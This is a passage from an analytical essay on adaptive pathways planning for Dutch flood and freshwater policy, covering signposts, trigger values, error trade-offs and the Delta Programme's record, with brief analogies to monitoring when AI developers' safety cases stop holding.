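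Haasnoot and colleagues also want plans for later measures to be ready when an opportunity arises for the government to use them. Such opportunities include maintenance on a sluice, or a dry year, when the public is more likely to support spending on water supply. They expect the country will not need the highest lake levels before 2080, but the rules that keep this option open have to start much earlier.

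Safety cases rarely have anything comparable. A developer might argue that a model is safe because it is not capable of serious harm, and plan to rely on safeguards once that is no longer true. But if the developer has already published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, it can't add safeguards to other people's copies.

### The same plan with a different target

How long the present plan lasts, given here as 30 years, depends on the target as well as the climate. While the researchers were finishing their paper, new model results suggested that their pathways matched a standard of one shortage in 100 years, much stricter than their stated target of one in ten. Under the stated target, the present plan might last about 50 years.

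If a target allows a 1 in 10 chance of a shortage each year, the chance of at least one shortage in 30 years is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. With a 1 in 100 target, it is about 26%. For the same lake and weather, a government that accepts the first target can wait 20 years longer before it needs a new measure.

The flood measures in the Waas study show this more systematically. Haasnoot and colleagues counted a measure as failed when total flood damage exceeded €2.5 billion. They doubled this limit for the egalitarians, who accept more flooding, and halved it for the individualists. If damage built up steadily at €50 million a year, a measure would reach its sell-by date after 50 years under the original limit, 100 years under the egalitarian limit and 25 years under the individualist limit. In the simulations, where damage came from individual floods, changing the limit moved the sell-by dates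 more than changing the climate scenario did.

A planner who studies only the climate may miss the largest source of disagreement about when a plan expires, which is the target the plan has to meet. A sell-by date is therefore of little use unless the target is stated with it.

### What the IJsselmeer case does not prove

Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their example. They based the sell-by dates on expert judgement, earlier studies and preliminary model results, because nobody had a model of the lower Rhine fast enough to test many measures over many simulated centuries. They had no model results for measures that reduce demand, so they estimated those effects with the regional water authorities. In their 2012 conference paper, they call a computer model "crucial" for determining sell-by dates, so the dates for the lake fall short of their own standard.

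Political targets cause a different problem, because the method needs numbers and policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague on purpose. The researchers suggest trying several numbers and showing policymakers what each would mean. That could start a useful discussion, but politicians who have avoided a number for good political reasons may not welcome it.

The map also works much better for one main objective than for several. The researchers had defined success as doing no harm to nature, but they expected a higher lake level to damage the shallow water where many species live, so they proposed building islands and new shallow zones to compensate. Without these, the pathways with a much higher lake level would meet the fresh-water target but would not count as successful.

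The researchers made many simplifying assumptions and call the case a first tentative test. Policymakers in the Delta Programme were interested in the method and included it in their guide to adaptive planning. The paper supports its claim that adaptive plans work better by citing computer experiments on airport planning, but these can't show whether real officials would act on a trigger. Researchers have since applied the method widely. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) analysed 238 papers and found that the method was moving from theory into practice, although it was still difficult to include many actors, hazards and values in one plan.

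### Comparison with Robust Decision Making

Planners who draw a map by hand can only consider the measures and scenarios they think of. In Robust Decision Making, a method associated with RAND, analysts use a computer to test a plan in thousands of simulated futures, then look for what the futures where it fails have in common. They revise the plan and repeat the test until they are satisfied.

*Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) applied both methods to floods on the Waas, using the same model and 20 possible measures. It counted deaths, damage and costs over 100 years. The simulated futures differed in climate, land use, dike strength, the damage a flood would do and the effect of cooperation with upstream areas.

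The Robust Decision Making analysis began with 5,000 futures without new measures. Flood damage exceeded €50 billion in 972 of them. A statistical search found that 91% of these 972 futures combined severe climate change with urban growth, and that 90% of all futures with this combination exceeded €50 billion in damage. If population density fell, there was little reason to act even under severe climate change.

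The researchers describe such a combination as a tipping point in several dimensions. This extension is useful because a single threshold for river flow would have triggered expensive work in futures where few people lived behind the dikes. A safety case may also lapse because of a combination of changes. A free program that lets a model retry failed attacks might matter little while each attempt is expensive, but a great deal once attempts cost almost nothing.

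They then tested and revised a series of 14 plans, using 70,000 model runs. They ended with an adaptive plan that first raises the dikes to withstand a river flow with a yearly chance of 1 in 500. If there are strong signs of severe climate change, it raises them again, to withstand a flow with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000.

The researchers used a computer to search for good pathways, each a sequence of up to three measures. It tested 1,000 pathways in 200 futures each, looking for low average deaths, damage and costs, and for results that varied little between futures. This left 11 pathways, ranging from cheap ones that let through more floods to expensive ones that prevented most of the harm. A few were almost as effective as the most expensive pathways and much cheaper on average, but their costs varied more. A finance ministry that needs a fixed budget might reasonably prefer a more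 expensive pathway with more predictable costs.

The 11 pathways also showed a weakness in using one map with several time axes. More severe climate change mostly brought the tipping points forward, which a second axis can show. But urban growth changed the layout of the map. Earlier evacuation alarms, for example, were useful only in futures where towns shrank, so planners would need a separate map for growing towns.

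Neither the search for pathways nor Robust Decision Making was clearly better. The search covered far more possibilities, but when the researchers scored the Robust Decision Making plan on the same measures, no pathway beat it on all of them. Producing that plan took about a third as many runs. It also came with an explanation of when and why the dikes would not be enough, which the search for pathways did not provide. But Robust Decision Making requires analysts to make many choices without guidance. For instance, after the first round, Kwakkel and colleagues lowered the damage they would tolerate from €50 billion to €10 billion, mainly because starting with the stricter limit would have made the search difficult. In a real case, they would have agreed the definition of success with stakeholders beforehand.

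The comparison covers only one invented river, and all three researchers had helped to develop the pathways method. The search was also broad because it used the optimisation program, so planners who follow the ten steps by hand should not expect the same coverage. Still, the researchers seem right that the methods complement each other. Planners can use Robust Decision Making to find the conditions under which measures fail and then build pathways around those conditions, or they can draw the pathways first and then stress-test them.

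The two sets of plans differed most in what triggered the next measure. In the computer's pathways, a new measure began only if floods had caused enough deaths or damage in the previous five years, so people had to suffer a flood before the plan changed. The plan from Robust Decision Making used a different signpost, the number of days a year on which the river is unusually low, averaged over 30 years. Low flows can reveal a changing climate before a great flood does, which would give engineers a chance to raise the dikes in time.

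## 2017 to 2019: choosing what to monitor and where to set the trigger

A pathways plan depends on someone noticing in time that the next measure is due. Planners had mostly chosen signposts and triggers by expert judgement, and had rarely tested beforehand whether these would give enough warning. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers in the Netherlands and New Zealand developed more careful ways to decide what to monitor and at what value to act.

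### Working back from the tipping point

Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, describe a design for the Delta Programme. Ordinary evaluation looks back and asks whether officials carried out their measures and whether these worked. An adaptive plan also needs monitoring that looks ahead, to see when the next measure should start and whether it is still the right one. The design has five steps:

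1. List the plan's key decisions, its tipping points and the assumptions on which it depends.
2. List the developments that could bring a decision forward or make an assumption fail.
3. Choose signposts for these developments.
4. Check whether each signpost would give a timely and reliable signal.
5. Select a combination of signposts that will also convince the people who have to act.

The Dutch plan assumes that the Rhine can bring at most 18,000 cubic metres of water a second into the country. Stronger German dikes could make this assumption false even if the climate did not change. To find such developments, the researchers fill in a grid. Its columns are climate, society and the economy, knowledge and innovation, and public preferences. Its rows run from causes through the water system to the effects on people.

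Planners time a decision by counting back from the date when the current measure is expected to fail. Suppose that a freshwater inlet becomes too salty to rely on in 2050 (all figures here are invented). The authorities could enlarge a supply channel, which takes 8 years, or build a new inlet upstream, which takes 15. The decision node is therefore 2042 for the channel and 2035 for the new inlet. The authorities can still choose the new inlet after 2035, but the region will then go without a reliable supply for a while. A measure may take less time if it builds on an earlier one.

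The trigger has to come before the decision node, because people need time to confirm the readings and argue about them. If that takes five years, the trigger should fire by 2030 to keep both options available.

The planners then have to turn this date back into a condition. Suppose the inlet will be closed for 20 days a year in 2030, and closures will grow by one day a year until they reach the tipping point of 40 days in 2050. A trigger of 20 days then leaves 20 years. But if closures grow by two days a year, the same trigger leaves only ten years, which is too short for the new inlet. To keep 20 years in the faster scenario, the planners would have to set the trigger at zero days, which means starting now.

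A trigger, unlike a tipping point, depends on how fast conditions change, because planners have to assume a speed when they convert lead time into a signpost value. They need a wider margin if the change might speed up, and a still wider one if it might be exponential.

### Signposts near the cause and near the damage

Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of signpost. Environment signposts track outside conditions, such as sea level. Performance signposts track how well the plan is meeting its objective, for instance by measuring flood damage.

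An environment signpost is closer to the source of the change, so fewer other factors disturb it and a trend shows up sooner. Global mean sea level, for example, should show faster sea-level rise earlier than a gauge on the Dutch coast would. Flood damage is much noisier because it also depends on what people have built behind the dike. But damage is more convincing, because a minister can dismiss a statistical trend in the world's oceans more easily than a flooded town, and preventing floods is some authority's job.

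The timing of a signal can differ widely between variables. Haasnoot, Schellekens and colleagues (2015), in *Transient scenarios for robust climate change adaptation*, had already pointed out that proof of climate change is hard to find in the variables that matter to water managers. For the Delta Programme, researchers generated many artificial series of weather and water levels, some for the present climate and others for a scenario with 4°C of warming by 2100. They then checked when a statistical test could tell the two apart, with a 5% risk of seeing a trend where there was none. For the yearly rainfall shortage, half the series gave a signal between about 2025 and 2035. The river's average summer flow would give one around 2035 to 2045, and sea level before 2035 on average.

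As on the Waas, low river flows can stand in for extreme floods, which are too rare to show a trend in time. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest monitoring the average summer flow, because the scenario that lowers it also raises the winter peaks. This works only if the two change together. If winter peaks rose while summer flow stayed the same, monitoring summer flow would give no warning.

Counting near misses can also give an earlier signal. The storm surge barriers in the south-west of the Netherlands seldom close, so it would take decades to establish that they are closing more often. The alarm to prepare for closing goes off more often than the barriers close, so the researchers list it as an additional signpost.

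Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018), in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*, applied the same idea to six places on the New Zealand coast. They considered a high-water level that the sea now has a 1% chance of reaching in any year. Their tipping point is the start of a ten-year period in which the sea reaches this level five times. Communities would get two warnings before that, both from smaller floods:

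- An early signal is the start of a ten-year period with five floods of a size that now has an 18% chance of occurring each year. It tells people to start planning.
- The trigger is the start of a ten-year period with five floods of a size that now has a 5% chance. It starts the process of changing to another measure.

Small floods can warn of large ones here because a rising sea lifts every high tide and storm surge by roughly the same amount. Across all six places and three scenarios, the median dates were 2030 for the early signal, 2043 for the trigger and 2054 for the tipping point. The eleven years between the trigger and the tipping point may be enough to build a sea wall, but moving a whole community could well take longer.

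These are medians, and the ranges around them overlap. Stephens and colleagues are 80% confident that the early signal would come before the tipping point, but only 50% confident that the trigger would. They conclude that it is difficult to find a trigger that will almost certainly fire before the tipping point but not decades too early. They therefore recommend adding social and economic signposts, such as whether people can still insure their houses.

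The New Zealand triggers also don't transfer well to other coasts. In Zanzibar, where tides vary a lot and storms add little, a small rise in sea level makes today's rare water levels common. The early signal is already occurring, and the tipping point would follow too soon for a useful sequence of warnings. In Galveston, Texas, the highest water comes from hurricanes, so five of today's 1% floods in ten years are unlikely before 2200. But one such flood can be so destructive that Stephens and colleagues would set a stricter tipping point of three of today's 5% floods in ten years.

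A developer faces the same choice with a chatbot whose safety case assumes that attackers lack good tools. The release of free programs that let a model retry failed attacks would be an environment signpost, and successful break-ins traced to the model would be a performance signpost. Break-ins would be more convincing evidence, but a developer that relied only on them would learn of the problem after people had been harmed.

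### What makes a signpost good enough

For the Delta Programme, Haasnoot and colleagues judged signposts and their trigger values by five criteria:

- Somebody can measure the signpost.
- It changes early enough to leave time for the next measure.
- It is reliable, with few false alarms and few missed adaptations.
- The people who have to act find it convincing, which usually means that they trust the source and the procedure.
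- It has a connection to an institution that can act on it.

The last criterion is easy to neglect. Even a perfectly measured trend will change nothing if it appears in a report that no authority has to respond to. CoastAdapt's *How to identify indicators for monitoring, evaluation and learning*, guidance for coastal managers, recommends linking every trigger to a specific next step, so that managers can go straight to a quick review of an action they have already planned.

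No single signpost is likely to be best on every criterion, so the researchers combined several. Their first two lists, one for floods and one for fresh water, were too long for the officials who had to use them. The researchers then merged the lists and separated the signposts people need to know from those that only help analysts explain a change. For each signpost, they recorded why they chose it and who should collect the data.

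The Delta Programme did not take the final step of setting a trigger value for each signpost. Instead, it counted any observed trend as a signal. This was easier to agree on, but a trend shows only that something is changing. Planners would still have to work out how much time was left before a particular tipping point. The programme assigned a Signal Group of ten experts to interpret the signals, and the group's first warnings led to research rather than new construction.

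Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, give more mathematical criteria. They judge a single signpost by its relevance multiplied by its observability, so a signpost that scores zero on either is useless. Relevance is how closely the quantity behind the signpost follows the uncertainty that could make the plan fail. Observability is how well planners can estimate that quantity from the data they have.

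The measures most relevant to a decision are often harder to estimate. For a levee built to withstand the 100-year flood, the most relevant measure is the size of that flood, but a 30-year record has only a 26% chance of containing a flood that large. The average of the yearly peak flows is much easier to estimate, but it could stay the same while the rare floods got worse.

Choosing the length of the record involves a similar compromise, because an average over more years is more precise but reacts more slowly. If the sea rises by 10 millimetres a year, a 20-year average of its level is always about 10 centimetres too low. That lag may be tolerable for a dam, but even a two-year average would probably be far too slow to track the capabilities of AI models.

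Raso and colleagues judge the whole set of signposts by completeness and parsimony. A complete set covers every uncertainty that could make the plan fail, and a parsimonious one does so with few signposts. One signpost can cover two uncertainties if both require the same response. For example, if heavier rain and new paving upstream would each require higher levees, planners can monitor the river's flow without needing to know which one increased it.

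Extra signposts can make a planner too confident. Two gauges on the same stretch of river, for example, will rise in the same wet years, so they are not independent evidence. Raso and colleagues would still keep a few more signposts than strictly necessary, because readings that nobody can explain may show that the plan itself needs reassessment.

They tested their criteria on the Niger River at Niamey, the capital of Niger, by supposing that the city had adopted an adaptive plan in 1985. The levees could hold 2,000 cubic metres a second, and the city would accept a flood once in 25 years. If floods became more frequent than that, it would raise the levees to hold 2,700. The researchers used the river's actual record up to 2013 to compare two signposts, the average yearly peak over the previous 15 years and the highest peak over the previous 25.

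The average was more precise, but it hardly responded to a change in how much the floods varied from year to year. The highest peak responded to both kinds of change but was much noisier. The average began to rise in 1997, while the highest peak stayed below even its lowest candidate trigger until 2010. Raso and colleagues therefore describe the average as an early warning and the highest peak as confirmation. The early warning was weaker than this suggests. The average did not pass its highest candidate trigger until 2012, when the highest peak also gave a clear signal, so a city that insisted on certainty would have had no earlier warning from monitoring both.

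### Who monitors, and for whom

Someone also has to monitor a signpost for the next thirty years. Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues (2017), in *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, ask who should monitor what, when and for whom. They studied the freshwater plan for the IJsselmeer, which begins with a reserve of 20 centimetres of water in the lake. In early 2014 they interviewed six people from the national water authority, the Delta Programme, two regional water authorities, a nature organisation and a farmers' organisation.

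The interviewees could easily name the assumptions behind the plan but found it very hard to name triggers. A regional water authority would want to act when the supply from the lake "frequently" fell short of what its region required. To use this as a trigger, someone would have to specify how often that is and how much water the region is entitled to. The nature organisation would accept no decline in species, but added that by the time anyone notices a decline, it is already too late.

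Hermans and colleagues trace the difficulty of setting triggers to two kinds of signpost. Technical signposts show whether the plan's assumptions about the outside world and the water system still hold. Setting triggers for these takes specialist knowledge and usually a separate study. Political signposts show whether the plan is making acceptable progress, and their triggers depend on what people are willing to accept.

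Officials may have reasons to avoid setting political triggers. An exact target removes the room for manoeuvre that a vague one gives them with voters and other organisations. The problem also seems remote, since the trigger might not be reached for decades. The only exact values mentioned in the interviews were those politicians had already agreed, such as the 20 centimetres, or those interest groups proposed to further their own cause. Six interviews about one lake can't show how common this is, but the incentive probably exists wherever the person who sets a trigger will later have to obey it.

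Monitoring also costs money, and the organisations that pay for it are often not the ones that use it. Local water managers collect much of the data, while ministries make the big decisions. Hermans and colleagues think the arrangement will last only if those who supply the information also benefit from it. *Keeping track of adaptation in the Dutch delta* (2016), advice from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, recommends deciding in advance who does what and when, and having a system for revising goals and plans when the evidence justifies it.

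People also adjust their behaviour to a threshold. Hermans and colleagues mention a water company that required central approval for replacing equipment above a certain price. Its engineers avoided the paperwork by ordering the parts separately, even though this cost more. Anyone who checked only the size of the orders would have thought the rule was working.

### Two ways for a trigger to go wrong

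Once planners have a signpost, they still have to choose the trigger value. Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time*, treat this as a choice between two errors. A false alarm is a trigger that fires although conditions have not changed. A missed adaptation is a trigger that stays silent although the plan has reached its tipping point. If S is the reading of the signpost and T is the trigger value, then

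P(false alarm) = P(S ≥ T, given current conditions)

P(missed adaptation) = 1 − P(S ≥ T, given tipping-point conditions)

Statisticians call a false alarm a Type I error and a missed adaptation a Type II error. The paper swaps the two terms in one sentence, so the plain names are less likely to confuse readers.

False alarms and missed adaptations both occur because readings vary even when the underlying conditions stay the same. In an invented example, a signpost's readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and they average 10 under current conditions and 16 at the tipping point. A trigger of 13 is 1.5 standard deviations from each average, so 6.7% of readings under current conditions would be false alarms and 6.7% of readings at the tipping point would be missed adaptations.

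Raising the trigger reduces false alarms but increases missed adaptations, and lowering it does the opposite. Only a better signpost, with less spread or a larger gap between the averages, can reduce both errors at once. Raso and colleagues recommend plotting both errors for every possible trigger value before adopting a plan. If both errors are low over a range of values, the signpost is good enough and the trigger belongs in that range.

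The formula calculates missed adaptations at the tipping point, which is too late to begin a measure with a long lead time. Planners could instead use the conditions they expect at the decision node. Suppose the average reading rises by half a point a year and the next measure takes four years. The average will then be 14 at the decision node, and a trigger of 13 would miss it 31% of the time.

### The Afsluitdijk test

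Raso and colleagues tested their method on the Afsluitdijk, the 32-kilometre dam that separates the IJsselmeer from the Wadden Sea. The law required a yearly failure probability of no more than 1 in 10,000. The dam did not meet this standard, so the government planned to renovate it. The researchers asked whether monitoring could show by about 2050 that the renovated dam needed a further change.

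They considered three pathways. If conditions stay roughly as expected, the dam keeps its renovated form. If the yearly probability of failure reaches 1 in 5,000, engineers raise the crest. If it falls to 1 in 12,000, they can remove part of the outer structure and use the space for nature and recreation. This last tipping point is unusual because the plan changes when the dam turns out to be safer than it needs to be.

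The speed of sea-level rise and the strength of storms could both change the risk. The researchers simulated waves washing over the dam for many combinations of the two, to find where the probability of failure would cross each limit. They then tested two signposts from the tide gauge at Den Oever, near the dam. One was the rate of sea-level rise averaged over ten years, and the other was the highest water level of each year, averaged over twenty years.

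By measuring the rate of sea-level rise, planners could detect a faster-rising sea with very little error, but not stronger storms, which can endanger the dam without changing the average sea level. A planner who assumed that only the sea level could change would have considered the rate an excellent signpost.

The yearly maximum water level reflects both the sea and the storms, and it detected both dangers. To find the best trigger for it, the researchers multiplied the probability of each error by its cost. Raising the dam unnecessarily would waste €380 million. Not raising it when necessary would add €320 million in flood risk, because the probability of failure would have doubled. The total was lowest for triggers between 2.3 and 2.6 metres, depending on whether the sea or the storms caused the danger.

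The same signpost was poor at detecting that the dam had become safer, and no trigger kept both errors low. This is probably because the change is much smaller. Going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 doubles the risk, while going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 12,000 reduces it by only a sixth. Adding readings from four neighbouring stations, adjusted to the conditions at the dam, helped considerably, but some risk of error remained even with a well-chosen trigger.

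Raso and colleagues assumed that the five stations gave independent readings. In the invented example, averaging four independent readings would halve the spread from 2 to 1, and a trigger of 13 would then give only a 0.1% chance of each error. But the same storm often hits neighbouring stations. If each pair of readings has a correlation of 0.5, the spread falls only to about 1.6. Raso and colleagues acknowledge that correlation would reduce the benefit and that more stations would be needed to compensate.

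The test has other limits. In the test, the dam could fail only through waves washing over it, and the two dangers changed one at a time. All storms could become stronger by the same amount, but they could not become more variable. The costs include only economic losses the researchers had figures for. Still, the test found a serious gap in a plausible signpost before anybody had to rely on it, and a developer could test a safety case's signposts in a similar way. The developer would need a model of how the readings would look once the case had failed, which is much harder to build for an AI system than for a dam.

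### When one error is much worse

The two errors at the Afsluitdijk cost about the same, so a trigger that balances them is reasonable. For many other plans, a missed adaptation would be far worse than a false alarm. Suppose a missed adaptation in the invented example costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. The table sets the cost of a false alarm at 1 and adds the expected costs of both errors, which gives the two states equal weight.

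| Trigger | False alarms | Missed adaptations | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.53 |
| 11 | 31% | 0.6% | 0.43 |
| 12 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.61 |
| 13 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 1.40 |
| 14 | 2.3% | 16% | 3.20 |

The best trigger is about 11, although almost a third of readings under current conditions would then set off a false alarm. The balanced trigger of 13 costs more than three times as much, and more than acting immediately without monitoring, which would cost 1.

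This result depends on giving both states equal weight. If planners thought current conditions were 20 times as likely as the tipping point, the difference in likelihood would cancel out the difference in cost, and the best trigger would be 13 again. Under deep uncertainty nobody can agree on these weights, so planners should at least say which ones they used.

The error rates also apply only to a single reading. If planners take an independent reading every year for ten years, a trigger of 13 has a 50% chance of at least one false alarm, and a trigger of 11 has a 97% chance. People will soon ignore a trigger that keeps giving false alarms, especially if each one requires an expensive response.

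One solution is to use several triggers, with cheap responses to the early ones. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest grading signals by the risk that an apparent trend is only chance: strong if the risk is below 5%, moderate from 5% to 15%, and weak up to 25%. A weak signal might justify a study or some preparation, while a large investment such as a new flood defence would normally need a strong one. But if a defence takes 20 to 30 years to build and being late would be disastrous, they would consider building it on a weak signal, particularly if the projections confirm it.

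The choice of trigger is partly political because false alarms and missed adaptations harm different people. Raso and colleagues suggest plotting the costs separately for each group. If a ministry pays for raising a dam and the people it protects suffer the flood, the ministry will tend to prefer a higher trigger than those people would. A developer that sets the trigger for its own safety case is in a similar position. It loses sales after a false alarm, while much of the harm from a missed adaptation falls on other people.

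Sometimes no trigger works well because readings at the tipping point overlap too much with readings under current conditions. Suppose the tipping-point readings averaged 12 instead of 16, with everything else as before. A trigger halfway between the two averages would produce each type of error 31% of the time. With a missed adaptation still 20 times as costly, the best trigger would be about 5, but more than 99% of readings under current conditions would exceed it, so the gauge would almost always trigger action.

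Under Raso and colleagues' rule, planners should look for a better signpost if no trigger keeps both errors tolerable. If they can't find one, or if it would cost more than it is worth, they should stop counting on adapting in time and take action now that will hold up across the plausible futures.

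## 2014 to 2026: pathways in government use

Planners can test a trigger on old river records, but they have no way to test whether a government will act when the trigger is reached. The Netherlands has had an adaptive national plan for floods and fresh water since 2014, but as of 2026 there is no clear case of a monitored trigger leading to a switch to a measure planners had prepared beforehand.

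Two Dutch practices come close to switching pathways. A water authority can start reinforcing a dike once the dike reaches the signal value set in law, and the national plan provides for adding more sand to the coast if the sea rises faster. Both practices respond to measurements, but they enlarge the present measure instead of replacing it. Much of the current work on dikes also follows from the new standards of 2017, not from changing water conditions.

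Twelve years is a short time for structures that last fifty years or more, so the lack of a switch doesn't prove that the method has failed. Officials' responses to the warnings they received are more informative.

### The 2014 decisions and the first warning

A committee the government set up in 2007 based its advice on a high estimate of sea-level rise, 1.3 metres by 2100, and urged the country to start preparing quickly. The Delta Programme, which followed in 2010, used a plausible range instead of a worst case, with an upper limit of 0.85 metres at first and 1 metre later.

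The programme's main choices, the delta decisions of 2014, combine near-term measures with options for later. For example, the water at the Gouda inlet is sometimes too salty to use, so the plan was to enlarge an alternative supply channel to 15 cubic metres a second. If the salt problem grew, the government could enlarge the channel again, to 24 cubic metres a second, or build another inlet upstream. It could also accept saltier water and let farmers change their crops. Haasnoot and colleagues note that the timing of such steps was only loosely related to the scenarios.

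The maps that officials used were much simpler than the ones researchers had designed. *Governance of Adaptive Delta Management in the Netherlands* (de Jong, 2021), a master's thesis based on interviews and policy documents, reports that they showed only the preferred strategy, without signposts or transfer stations. Local authorities hardly used scenarios or pathways. Tipping points were also more flexible than in theory, because officials could not say in advance when a strategy would stop being affordable or acceptable. The simplest explanation for the lack of a clear case may be that nobody had set a trigger.

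The programme relied instead on a review every six years and on yearly advice from its Signal Group of ten experts. The reviews alone would do little to help the programme respond to information that emerged early in a six-year cycle. Some of the people involved nonetheless doubted that the country needed the group, since the programme already used scenarios and updated its plans at each review.

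In 2017 the group warned that the sea might rise faster than in the programme's scenarios. No measure started earlier as a result. The Delta Programme commissioned a study of how such a rise would affect its plan, and the government set up a six-year research programme, Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging, which finished in June 2026. Research is a reasonable response to a weak signal, but the final results came nine years after the warning, and doing research does not postpone a decision node.

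### When measures wear out faster than they can be replaced

The Delta Programme's 2020 study used projections in which rapid ice loss from the Antarctic ice sheet raises the sea off the Dutch coast by 1.1 to 2 metres by 2100 in the median cases. Its researchers considered this unlikely but plausible. Until about 2050, these projections are similar to the programme's own scenarios, and the present strategy is adequate. After that, the sea rises much faster.

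Some effects grow out of proportion to the rise in sea level. The Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam closes about once every 15 years, but would close three times a year after 1 metre of rise and 30 times a year after 1.5 metres. The Eastern Scheldt barrier, designed to close once a year on average, would close 45 times a year after 1 metre and would be closed almost permanently after 1.3 metres. The Dutch coast now needs about 12 million cubic metres of sand a year. It would need 20 times as much if the sea rose by 60 millimetres a year, which could happen by the end of the century with high warming.

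The researchers also compared how long measures take to prepare with how long they are meant to last:

| Measure | Lead time (years) | Intended life (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Storm surge barrier | 20–40 | 50–200 |
| New land in the sea | 5–20 | over 100 |
| Pumps | 2–10 | 20–50 |
| Flood-proof buildings | 2–10 | 30–150 |
| Sand on the coast | up to 5 | 1–10 |

A measure designed for half a metre of sea-level rise could last 10 years instead of 65. Under another set of projections, such measures taken after 2050 would last roughly 25 to 35 years instead of 10 to 20, but that is still short for a large structure.

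A simple calculation shows why this matters for a pathway. Suppose that each measure copes with a further h metres of rise, that the sea rises by r metres a year, and that each measure takes T years to plan and build. A measure then lasts h / r years. Planners can finish one measure before they start on the next only if

h / r ≥ T

If the sea rises by 10 millimetres a year, a measure that copes with half a metre of rise lasts 50 years. With a lead time of 30 years, planners can wait 20 years before preparing the next one. At 60 millimetres a year, each measure lasts about 8 years, so planners have to start on the next one about 22 years before the current one is completed, and would have three or four large projects under way at any time. To avoid this, they would need measures that each cope with at least 1.8 metres, and they would have to commit to these while still unsure how far the sea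 will rise. An AI developer who needs three months to prepare stronger safeguards has the same problem if each set of safeguards lasts only two months.

This result corrects the method's original claim that a new climate scenario changes only the dates on the map. If the sea rises fast enough, some measures would last so briefly that planners should skip them. For instance, they could accept higher water behind the Maeslant barrier so that it closes less often, but they would also have to raise the dikes upstream, and the gain might last only a few years.

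According to the study, if the Maeslant barrier were allowed to close no more than once a year, the country would need to replace it around 2075 at the earliest in the programme's own scenarios, and around 2060 with high emissions and rapid ice loss. If planning and building take 30 years, replacing it by 2060 would require a decision by 2030.

### Waiting for a flood

A government that does not act on early signals may still act after a disaster. Researchers at Deltares, a Dutch research institute, and VU University tested what this could do to house prices in an imaginary coastal city between now and 2200. Van Ginkel reports in *New study of the relationship between climate change and socio-economic tipping points* that they ran 396,000 model experiments. These varied sea level rise, the storms, how far buyers took flood risk into account, and the city's policy. In some runs the city raised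 its dikes well in advance, and in others it waited until a flood or near-flood.

Housing crashes occurred mainly in runs where the Antarctic ice melted quickly. Only a very proactive policy could then keep up with sea level rise, and a city that reacted late faced a real risk of a crash. In the milder and more probable scenarios, a crash happened only if buyers panicked. They underestimated the risk after a long period with few storms, then overestimated it after a sudden flood or near miss.

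The researchers wanted to find conditions under which a crash is possible, so the share of runs that ended in one is not a forecast, however many experiments they ran. No real city behaves exactly like the model, either. But the experiments do identify a cost that a comparison of dike spending with flood damage would leave out. Engineers can use a near miss as a signpost because it comes before the flood damage, but the near miss can itself cause losses for homeowners.

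### A small group and a second warning

An outside evaluation of the Signal Group appeared in September 2022, and in March 2024 the Delta Commissioner, who heads the programme, decided how to respond (Deltacommissaris, 2024). The evaluators had suggested giving core members at least one day a week for the work. The commissioner chose a "light" organisation that would not need much more time in total. The group would keep advising the commissioner, but it would not collect its own data and would stay separate from the six-yearly review. It published no advice for 2023.

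Eight months later, the group also issued a warning about river flows (Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma, 2024). It had compared measurements from ten rivers in north-western Europe since 1950. Combining rivers makes a trend easier to see because a dry year in one river has less influence on the result. Low flows had fallen strongly since the mid-1990s. The Rhine's average summer flow was already at or below the low end of the range projected for 2050 in the programme's middle dry scenario.

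This looks like what an adaptive plan is supposed to detect, a signpost changing faster than expected on a problem that planners thought would come first. The group advised investigating whether other drought indicators showed the same trend, and whether this was a reason to revise the scenarios and bring measures forward. Caution was reasonable, because people upstream may be taking more water, which would explain part of the fall, and the lowest weekly flows of the Meuse were somewhat higher than in the scenarios. But the programme had no recorded value at which the investigation would end and the next measure would begin.

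The same data also weaken the case for using summer flow as an early signpost for winter floods. The Signal Group found that low flows were falling across the region, but it found no rising trend in high flows, and peaks had if anything become smaller. The Rhine's average winter flow may be rising, and a trend in peaks could still appear. For now, a planner who raised river dikes because summers were dry might be responding to a false alarm.

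The group also asked for more intensive and permanent monitoring of signs that the climate is approaching abrupt changes, such as rapid ice loss in Antarctica. This was a large request because the programme had just decided to keep its monitoring group small.

### What the research programme changed

The research programme first tried to draw full pathways for sea-level rise. Consultants produced a set in early 2025, but there were so many possible end states and routes between them that the overview became too complex. The programme replaced the pathways with timelines that mark future problems and when decisions are needed. ENW's *Tijdlijnen Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging* (2026), advice from the Expertise Network for Flood Protection, welcomes the timelines as a step forward but finds important gaps. The programme's report did not explain how its writers had selected the measures,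 and it mentioned that the sea might rise faster without working out alternative timelines for that case. An ordinary pathways map can show faster rise with a second time axis, a useful feature that the simpler format lost.

ENW also found an example of how much a tipping point depends on its definition. The timelines report stated that the tidal flats of the Wadden Sea can keep up with sea level rise below 20 to 30 millimetres a year. ENW pointed to a study in which the flats' growth already falls behind at about 4 millimetres a year, and the Delta Programme's 2020 study had put the critical rate at 6 to 10 millimetres. Part of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as "drowning". Someone who wants to preserve the flats would be warned far too late if they based their trigger on the highest figure.

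The minister reported the programme's conclusions to parliament in June 2026. According to Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (2026), sea-level rise does not require a decision this century to change the strategy of dikes and movable barriers. The Maeslant and Eastern Scheldt barriers will need replacing between 2070 and 2100 because of their age. The sea will probably have risen about 70 centimetres by then. If planning and building take 30 years, the replacements will have to be chosen between 2040 and 2070.

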